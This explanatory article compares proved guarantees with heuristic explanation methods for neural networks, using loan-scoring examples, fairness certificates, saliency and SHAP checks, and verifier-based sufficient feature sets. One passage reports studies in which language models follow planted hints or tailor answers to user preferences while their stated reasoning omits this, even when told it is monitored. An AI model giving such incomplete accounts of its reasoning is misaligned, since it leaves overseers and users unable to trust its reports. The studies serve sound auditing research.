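# Proved guarantees and heuristic explanations for neural networks, and why Lipschitz and VC-dimension bounds say little about large ones

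## What it means to guarantee something about a neural network

A guarantee about a neural network is a statement about the network's behaviour, with a proof that the statement is true whenever certain listed assumptions hold. Lenders, hospitals and their regulators ask for guarantees because a trained network consists of thousands to billions of numbers, and reading those numbers does not reveal what the network will do with the next case. Instead, they usually receive the output of a heuristic explanation method, which reports what a model relied on but has no theorem to establish when the report is right. Some proved guarantees are strong, but others are so weak that they exclude nothing.

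### Networks, data and error

A neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, and returns one or more numbers, which a fixed rule turns into a decision. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a doctoral thesis, writes the function as

f(x) = W_D Φ(W_{D−1} Φ(… Φ(W_1 x)))

Each W is a table of numbers, the weights of one layer. Φ is a simple non-linear operation, commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The weights start out random. Training then changes them in small steps, each meant to reduce the average error on the training data, a set of examples with known answers.

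The theory also assumes, as an idealisation, that training examples and future cases come independently from one source, the data distribution, which assigns a probability to every pair of input and correct answer. For a bank, the source might be everyone who applies for a personal loan this year, together with whether they repay. The network's true error is the probability of a wrong answer on a new case from that source, which nobody can observe directly. The training error is the share of wrong answers on the training data, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors. A table that stores every training example and guesses on everything else has a training error of zero and a true error no better than chance, so a low training error alone does not show that the true error is low. Practitioners therefore set aside held-out data, which are examples from the same source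 not used in training.

Users of a network ask why it gave a particular output (explanation) and how often it will be wrong on new data (generalisation). The answers are largely independent. A bank may know that its model errs on 5% of applicants but not know why it refused one of them. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes most explanation methods as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and cites work in which researchers designed networks that manipulate the resulting explanations. Formal methods avoid that problem, but their running time on neural networks can grow exponentially.

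### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a bank states that its loan model ignores sex. Nobody can prove or refute this claim until it specifies the quantity it bounds, the inputs it covers, its assumptions, its confidence level and who can check it.

The choice of quantity matters most. On the weakest reading, the bank deleted the column for sex before training. That describes only the data file, and other columns may carry the same information. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, trained models to predict gender from the remaining columns of a Taiwanese dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients. Their best models reached an AUC of 0.65. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; guessing gives 0.5.) The signal was modest, and it was stronger when age and marital status were included.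 The models were logistic regressions and ensembles of decision trees, but a neural network could use the same information because it is in the data.

A stricter reading is that changing the entry for sex, and nothing else in the application, never changes the decision. This is a form of individual fairness. The bank could instead bound the statistical parity gap, the difference between the approval rates of men and women. A model can meet the first condition and still have a large gap. If the column for sex is removed, the condition holds for every possible applicant, but the model might still approve 60% of men and 45% of women through its use of marital status and credit limit.

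A guarantee also depends on which inputs it covers. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the flip test with a tiny hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience. That makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in sex. With a score of 5 and five years of experience, both members of the pair get a positive answer. With a score of 1 and three years, the woman gets a positive answer and the man a negative one. The claim that the network ignores sex is therefore true for the first pair but false for the whole domain. A guarantee can also cover part of the domain. For scores of 4 and 5, Kim and colleagues calculate that the output always lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. Both ranges are above the decision threshold of zero, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%, without running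 the network on any of them.

The same method certified between 19% and 91% of the input domain for twelve networks trained on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Almost all of the rest stayed undecided, meaning the software neither proved the property there nor showed that it fails throughout. It did find individual counterexamples for all twelve networks.

Those percentages weight every combination of attributes equally. Real applicants are concentrated in some combinations, so a certificate for 91% of conceivable people may cover more or less than 91% of actual ones. Parity claims need different assumptions. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the parity gap using a network's weights and aggregate facts about the population, such as the difference between the two groups' averages on each input. If the published statistics do not describe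 the bank's applicants, the proof is still valid for a population with those statistics, but it does not guarantee the bound for the bank's applicants.

The confidence level depends on how the claim is established. A calculation over all inputs in a region, like that of Kim and colleagues, holds with certainty if the software is correct. A claim based on a random sample can be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative, and the confidence level limits how often that happens. With these parts filled in, the bank's sentence might become "It is certain that, for at least 90% of all combinations of the inputs, counted equally, changing the entry for sex leaves the output of this network unchanged."

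Only someone who holds the weights can check that sentence, which in practice means the bank. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets customers check it too, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a calculation is correct without disclosing its secret inputs. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of weights, so that it cannot certify one model and apply another. Each customer then receives a certificate that the decision does not depend on the sensitive attributes, for that customer and for anyone close enough on the other attributes. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce and filled 43.5 kilobytes. Zhang and colleagues produced a zero-knowledge proof for the parity gap of a network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds.

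A guarantee can be fully specified and still be vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing. An example is a bound that puts the error rate at no more than 300%. Nagarajan gives the standard case, a classical bound on the generalisation gap that grows like √(p/m), where p is the number of weights and m the number of training examples. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, that comes to about 450%, ignoring constants, although no gap can exceed 100%. Fairness certificates can be vacuous too. When Kim and colleagues ran an earlier tool, Fairify, on their 32 networks, it certified 0% of the inputs for 13 of them, and a guarantee of "at least 0%" is true of any model.

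### The held-out test as a yardstick

For the question of how often a network errs, there is a guarantee that is almost never vacuous and needs only a short calculation. Fix the trained network, then draw n new examples. Let X_i equal 1 if the network is wrong on example i and 0 if it is right. The average of the X_i is the held-out error, and its expected value is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem of 1963 about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits how far apart the two can be:

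P(|held-out error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Call the acceptable risk of a misleading sample δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ, and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With n = 10,000, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A network that gets 500 of 10,000 held-out cases wrong therefore has a true error between 3.6% and 6.4%, unless the sample was one of the 5% for which the bound fails.

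The derivation doesn't use the number of weights, so the margin is the same for a network with a hundred weights as for one with a hundred billion. This makes 1.4 points a fair baseline for judging any more sophisticated bound on the same quantity. Halving the margin takes four times as much data. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* estimates that a one-point margin requires roughly 15,000 examples. That figure guards against a misleading sample in one direction only; guarding against both takes about 18,400.

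The bank can't get a valid guarantee by applying the formula to its training data, a mistake Nagarajan works through. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function fixed before the sample is drawn, and few samples are misleading for any one such function. But different functions have different misleading samples, and training picks its function by searching for one with few errors on the sample. The stored table of examples can make no errors on the training data and still do badly on new inputs. A valid guarantee from training data has to cover every function that training might have picked, which makes it depend on the size of the network again.

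### What the test needs, and what it leaves out

The test examples must be fresh. One held-out set can still be used to compare 20 models if nobody chose them by looking at that set, because dividing the 5% risk among them widens the margin only from 1.4 to 1.8 points. Repeated tuning against the same set is worse, because each new model then depends on the test data. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a classification program for 200 rounds, tested every proposal on one fixed set, and then checked the accepted changes on 50,000 other examples. Under the worst acceptance rule, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not improvements. Their own procedure, which returned only the decision to accept or reject and required stronger evidence as the search went on, accepted no false improvements.

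The examples must also be independent and come from the population on which the network will be used. Ten thousand copies of one loan application give no more information than one. The University of Washington's *Deep Learning Generalization*, a set of lecture slides, lists common violations of these conditions: image collections gathered in slightly different ways, patients who were tested because they had symptoms, and data produced by interaction with the system itself. Lending data have a similar problem, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lent to them. If the economy changes after the test, the 1.4 points apply only to the earlier population, and the held-out data can't reveal the change.

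A margin of 1.4 points is also too wide to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from zero. This is partly because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

| Held-out examples | Margin around any observed error rate (Hoeffding, 95%) | Highest failure rate consistent with no observed failures (95%) |
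|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | ±0.43 points | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.14 points | 0.0003% |

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes a test that needed fewer than 10,000 samples to establish that a system gives a ridiculous answer less than 0.052% of the time. The test uses the Chernoff bound, which is sharper than Hoeffding's inequality; with Hoeffding's, it would require more than five million samples. Even the sharper method needs about three million cases without a failure to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate. The margin is also wider for small groups. If 500 of the 10,000 held-out applicants are over 70, the margin for that group is 6 percentage points.

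The test also doesn't show why a network makes its predictions, and networks with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in how they use an input. Two of the Adult networks have accuracies of 85.24% and 85.19%, a difference too small for a held-out set of ordinary size to detect. For one, Kim and colleagues certified that flipping the entry for sex leaves the prediction unchanged on 90.68% of the input domain. For the other, they certified this on only 19.12% and found 71,012 counterexamples.

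### Why anyone wants another kind of bound

A held-out set already bounds average error well, so bounds computed from the training data need some other justification. Nagarajan's is mainly scientific. The held-out bound is about as tight as a bound can be, but as an explanation it amounts to "the network does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data". Explaining why learning works requires predicting the result from what was available during training. There are also practical motives, since labelled examples cost money and could be used for training instead, and a good theory might suggest better training methods.

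The case for bounds computed from the weights is different, and probably stronger for someone who has to approve a system. Some claims are about every possible input, and sampling can only estimate a rate. One of the German credit networks that Kim and colleagues examined, with age as the protected attribute, has an input domain of over 435 trillion possible applicants. A million random tests would cover about one in 435 million of them. That is enough to estimate an average, but it can't show that no applicant would be treated differently because of age.

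The best-known attempts to bound average error without fresh data use either the VC dimension, the largest number of points that an architecture can label in every possible way, or a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. For comparison, testing on 10,000 fresh examples gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points. *Generalization in Classification* estimates that classical guarantees of this type, fixed before training, would require perhaps trillions of examples for deep networks that generalise well from thousands.

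## Testing a heuristic explanation before relying on it

Suppose the bank's network refuses an applicant, and the bank sends a chart in which income has the longest bar. The chart comes from a heuristic explanation method and could be wrong. A reviewer can test it by randomising the network's weights to see whether the chart changes, comparing it with the output of other methods, and trying the method on cases where the answer is known. These tests can expose a wrong explanation, but a method that passes them may still be wrong about the next applicant.

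### What the methods compute

Gradient saliency differentiates the network's output with respect to each input. The gradient for income is the change in the score per unit of income, for a very small change. For an image, the method gives one number per pixel, displayed as a heat map. Reading these numbers as importance assumes that the network responds to large changes in the input as it does to very small ones. If a score rises by one point for every $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and then stays flat, the gradient for an applicant who earns $60,000 is zero, although income contributed 50 points.

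Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as an income of zero, to the actual input x. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a general formula. With a single baseline, the attribution for feature j is

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first five-sixths of the line and 0 after that, so income gets 60 × 5/6 = 50 points. With a baseline of $50,000, income would get no points. The user has to assume that the baseline is the right comparison, and that the network's behaviour along the line matters even where the inputs don't resemble any real applicant.

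LIME needs no access to the weights. It samples inputs around the case, runs the network on them, fits a linear model that gives the nearest samples the most weight, and reports the coefficients. These are accurate if the network is close to linear across the sampled neighbourhood. For the applicant on $60,000, the coefficient for income is zero if the neighbourhood is a few hundred dollars wide and positive if it extends $30,000 in each direction. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that neither LIME nor integrated gradients guarantees anything about where the decision changes.

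SHAP treats the features as players in a game and uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The value v(S) of a set S of features is the network's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest are filled in from a baseline distribution, usually the training data. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in v when that feature joins the set, taken over all orders in which the features can join. With 30 features there are about a billion sets, so software usually samples them. The user has to assume that an average over filled-in cases answers the question about this applicant, even though some of those cases may be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

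Sparse autoencoders explain the inside of a network, usually a language model. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this vector from a few of its many features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction and each z measures how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most of the z at zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for a small Google model, 32 times the number of entries in its activation vector. Another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label, such as "sentiment terms". The label explains the model's behaviour only if the activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, training finds those directions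 rather than others that rebuild the vector equally well, and the model uses them.

Stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. It requires no extra procedure to obtain, but it explains the answer only if it describes what determined the answer.

### Randomise the weights

If an explanation looks the same for a trained network and one with random weights, it can't be describing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this comparison to test saliency maps in 2018, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) summarises their finding that the maps can remain visually plausible after randomisation. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scan study in which standard analysis software found significant responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people.

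Some methods pass this test. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes an explanation method for image classifiers and compares its output before and after re-initialising parts of the model. On photographs of birds and of aircraft, the rank correlation with the original output fell from 1 to about 0, while accuracy fell from about 92% to 1.5% or less.

The results are worse for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on the activations. They then measured how well a language model could recognise the text that activates each feature from the feature's label. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. A control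 that fed the model pure noise scored near chance, so the measure wasn't simply broken. A likely explanation is that random layers pass on regularities already in the text. The trained and random models did differ on another measurement. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

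Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder. In their mildest version, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on four standard measures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
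| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. When the directions could not move at all, reconstruction fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, which seems right. Still, a high score on these measures is poor evidence that a feature is real.

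A better-designed search can pass the test of finding few or no features in a random model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a method that searches for features in the individual numbers of the activation vector. On random versions of three models, it found 0, 0 and 11 of the 175 features it looked for.

Passing is a low bar, however. An explanation that blames the wrong learned feature will also change when the weights do.

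### Compare the methods with one another

When methods disagree, it helps to check first whether they measure the same thing. For the applicant on $60,000, gradient saliency correctly gives income 0, because a little more income wouldn't raise the score. Integrated gradients also correctly gives it 50, because having no income would have lowered the score by 50 points.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model's mechanism. The field has no agreed way to choose between them.

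The measures meant to settle such disputes also give conflicting rankings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited a standard set of quality measures. For very different autoencoders, the rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44. For variants of one design, which developers usually need to compare, the correlation was 0.08. Two of the measures could even give an autoencoder worse scores as training went on.

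Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because methods that share an assumption also share the errors it causes. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients both depend on a baseline, so a poorly chosen baseline can distort both explanations. The common attribution methods all recover the behaviour of a linear model, but that behaviour can already be read from the model's coefficients.

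### Try cases where the answer is known

The most informative test of an explanation uses a case where the tester already knows what the network relies on. Turan's *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* cites a study of chest X-rays that compared explanation methods with a human benchmark and found none of them accurate and reliable. But a heat map that misses the diseased area may be either a bad explanation or a good explanation of a network that relied on the wrong part of the image.

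Synthetic data avoid this ambiguity because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations out of 3,200 directions, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200. So an autoencoder can recover the true directions, but you can't tell from its reconstruction score whether it has.

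Researchers can also train a behaviour into a language model and check whether a tool finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four techniques on 61 such models and found that success depended on how the model had acquired the behaviour. One technique did about 2.5 times worse on models that had learned the behaviour from another model's outputs than on those trained directly, even though both groups showed it equally often. A tool's success on planted behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to how well it finds natural ones.

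Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict its natural behaviours. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The researchers had already run the edit, so they knew the answer. Some agents could also consult sparse-autoencoder features or one of two other activation-reading tools. None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Their output often included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

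Researchers usually test a model's stated reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a complete account of the reasoning would mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, collected 10,276 such switches from 12 models with downloadable weights. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. When the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%.

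These percentages depend heavily on how the tests are run and scored. A different procedure for judging the same texts gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young measured 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025 with less explicit hints. It also matters which text the user sees. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions. All three usually followed a misleading hint, but Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

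*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test closer to how people now use these systems. The researchers gave 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights, information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning. They put it either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. They then counted how often, when a model tailored its answer, its reasoning said it had decided to do so. For every model, the rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the preference came through a tool, and it was also lower when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

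Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in up to 60% of cases in some settings, so the reasoning had affected those answers. When they sampled 16 responses per question, one small model mentioned a professor's suggestion at least once about 90% of the time. More samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata. The distinction is fair, but someone who needs to know whether the hint affected a particular answer still can't find out from reasoning that omits it.

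A model's written reasoning is more dependable when the model needs it to reach its answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) confirmed on eleven models that the reasoning stays informative when using a hint requires a calculation. This is somewhat reassuring about complicated misbehaviour, but less so about a simple bias, which the model can act on without working anything out.

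### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better testing can't make every use of an attribution method reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the network's output minus the network's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

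Two models can give income the same attribution even when earning more would raise an applicant's score in one and lower it in the other. In the first model, the score rises steadily from 0 at no income to 50 at $50,000. In the second, it rises from 0 to 80 at $40,000, then falls to 50 at $50,000. For an applicant who earns $50,000, with a baseline of zero income, completeness requires an attribution of 50 in both models.

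The theorem turns this into a statement about any rule for reading attributions. Let the sensitivity of a rule be its worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and its specificity the worst-case chance of raising no alarm when it is absent. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what random guessing achieves. If a rule always has at least a 90% chance of recognising a model in which more income hurts, then for some model in which it helps, the rule raises a false alarm at least 90% of the time.

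The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the possible models include simple piecewise-linear functions with the behaviour at issue, which holds for ReLU networks of moderate size. Because this is a worst-case result and trained networks might behave better than the counterexamples, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

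Narrower questions can still be answered. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, their formula gives five random trials a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, of detecting that a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by at least 1%. The trials never produce a false positive. Testing ten features at once this way takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. But many practical questions involve only one feature. For example, the bank can find out whether sex affected a particular refusal by changing that entry and running the network again.

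Retraining can also change which features a network relies on. Income and credit limit tend to rise together, so one network may rely on income while an equally accurate one relies on credit limit. If the bank retrains and gets the second network instead of the first, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays the same misdescribes one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it puts every pair of features in order). Reporting the two features as tied gives up completeness, and is often the most honest option.

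### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Researchers in formal explainability, who define explanations in logic and prove them, object more specifically that Shapley values can assign credit or blame to irrelevant features. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The values of the features in such a set fix the decision whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee.

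Suppose a lender approves everyone with a steady job and everyone without debts, and an applicant has both a job and debts. The job alone guarantees approval and the debts don't, so the debts are irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally common, the approval rate is 3/4 overall, 1 for people with jobs and 1/2 for people with debts. Adding the debts first changes the approval rate by −1/4, and adding them after the job changes it by 0, so their Shapley value is the average, −1/8. The job's value is 3/8. The chart would show the debts counting against an applicant whose approval they could not affect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers from 2020 that found a similar fault in one version of SHAP, which can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features.

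Defenders can reply that −1/8 is the right answer to a different question, since debts do lower the approval rate among applicants in general. Another option is to keep Shapley's rule but change what it divides, by giving a set of features the value 1 if it fixes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. The job then gets 1 and the debts get 0. But this requires a proof for every set about all possible values of the remaining features, and sets that heuristics select may well turn out not to fix the decision.

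### When the model's maker gains from the explanation

The tests in this section are designed to catch honest mistakes. A developer who knows which explanation method an auditor will run can build a model whose explanations hide the features it uses, as researchers have done with classifiers. A bank that wants its model to look fair has a reason to do this. If the bank knows the auditor's method, a heuristic explanation that agrees with the bank's account is no evidence for that account. The auditor then needs either a guarantee or the freedom to run the model on inputs the bank did not choose.

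Heuristics have been useful where nobody has such a motive. Turan credits them with exposing biases in established image classifiers, in 2019 work by Lapuschkin and colleagues on "Clever Hans" predictors. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Heuristics can also be applied to models far too large for any current proof.

Heuristic explanations work best as a source of hypotheses to check directly. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code generated random numbers from two parameters called "max" and "min", and an AI investigator suspected that these names were misleading the model. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

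## Proving that chosen input features or circuit parts are enough

A sufficient feature set is a group of input features whose values fix a network's decision, whatever values the other features take within a stated range. Most researchers call it an abductive explanation. Software called a network verifier proves that the set is sufficient, so this kind of explanation suits an auditor who has reason to distrust the party supplying it. Researchers have also begun to use verifiers to prove that a few neurons or filters inside a network can reproduce the whole network's output.

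### Finding a sufficient set

Take a network, an input x and a region R of alternative inputs. A set S of features is sufficient if

decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ in R that has the same values as x on the features in S

The region can contain every possible input, but for images it is usually a small ball around x, in which each pixel's brightness differs from its value in x by at most ε.

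The set of all features is always sufficient but uninformative, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A smallest set has the fewest features of any sufficient set.

Suppose a model accepts an applicant if 3a + 2b + c is at least 3, where each feature lies between 0 and 1, and one applicant has a = b = c = 1. Fixing a at 1 keeps the score at 3 or above, so {a} is sufficient. Fixing both b and c at 1 does the same, so {b, c} is also sufficient. Neither b nor c is enough alone, because the score could drop to 2 with only b fixed and to 1 with only c fixed. Both sets are therefore minimal, but {a} is the smallest.

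The standard way to find a minimal set is a deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, and use a verifier to check whether the decision can change when this feature and all those freed earlier vary together.
3. If the decision can change, fix the feature again. If it can't, leave the feature free.
4. Go on until every feature has had a turn. The features that are still fixed form the set.

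In the example, suppose the algorithm tries freeing a first. With b and c fixed, the score can't fall below 3, so a stays free. Freeing b as well would let the score drop to 1, and freeing c instead would let it drop to 2, so both stay fixed and the result is {b, c}. If the algorithm starts with b or c, it ends with {a}.

The deletion order matters just as much for real networks. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) compared orders on a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs. Their own order starts with the pixels that, when varied alone, can reduce the chosen class's lead the least. It left an average of 287 pixels fixed, compared with 852 for an older order.

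Checking every feature separately and then freeing all the harmless ones together would be faster, but it can give a wrong answer. In the example, varying a alone leaves a score of at least 3, varying b alone leaves at least 4, and varying c alone leaves at least 5. Each feature passes its own check, yet the score can fall to 0 if all three vary. But Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the algorithm can safely fix several features at once if freeing each one on its own, on top of those already free, would change the decision.

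### How a verifier checks a set

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and an outcome to rule out. It proves that no input in the region produces the outcome, finds an input that does, or stops without an answer. To check whether a set of features is enough to determine the network's decision on an input, the user restricts the region to inputs with the same values for those features and uses the verifier to try to rule out any other decision.

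The technique that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a small three-input network. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. To test whether the second and third inputs are enough, we hold them fixed and let the first vary from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. The same calculation for the other neurons and then the outputs puts class 1 between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, which proves that the second and third inputs are enough.

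Simple ranges can be much too wide because they don't account for neurons sharing inputs. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, each term in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, so bound propagation gives a maximum of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. A widely used method called CROWN reduces this problem by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of constants.

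Branching removes the problem by splitting a ReLU into its two cases. The second term is zero if x is at least 0, and the first term is zero if x is negative. In both cases the sum is at most 1. A branch-and-bound verifier calculates bounds for each case, splits further wherever they are inconclusive, and searches for counterexamples as it goes.

Exact solvers encode the whole network as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, and pass the problem to general-purpose optimisation software. Given unlimited time, they settle every query, as does branch and bound, but in practice users set a time limit. Bound propagation alone certifies only true claims, but it may not certify all of them.

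When a verifier stops without deciding whether a feature can be freed, the deletion algorithm has to keep that feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

### Why small sets are expensive

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but every known method for finding one, or ruling one out, can take exponential time. With 100 ReLUs whose state is undecided, branching could in the worst case produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Most queries are far easier than that, which is why verifiers are useful. However, the deletion algorithm needs up to one query per feature, or 784 for a small image of a handwritten digit.

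Finding a smallest set is harder still, since it requires showing that every smaller set fails. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 proof that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, one level above NP. Under standard assumptions, no method can solve it with a polynomial number of verifier queries. The paper also proves that the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for networks that only combine features in groups of a small, constant size, as long as those groups can overlap.

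The difficulty largely disappears for neural additive models, which pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to bound how much each feature could lower the score, and sort the features by that amount. They then free as many as possible, starting with those that could lower the score least. The method works directly on the model 3a + 2b + c, because it is additive. The applicant's score of 6 can fall by 3 points before the decision changes. Freeing c can lower the score by 1 point and freeing b by 2, which together reach that limit and leave {a} as the smallest sufficient set. A binary search over the sorted features finds how many can be freed, and the number of queries it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

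Additive models can't represent interactions, such as debts that matter only when income is low. Refaeli and colleagues allow interactions within small, non-overlapping groups of features and treat each group as one unit. This still yields provably smallest sets. On a German credit dataset, their sets contained 31% of the features on average and took 3.6 minutes to find, compared with 66% and 51 minutes when features were deleted in a fixed order. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, their sets contained 21% of the features and took 12 minutes, compared with 55% and 50 minutes. The proofs covered changes of up to 0.1 in each feature. For a bank that can choose its model, this is probably the most practical method in this section.

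### Results for image classifiers

Most of the recent work uses ordinary networks trained on three standard sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

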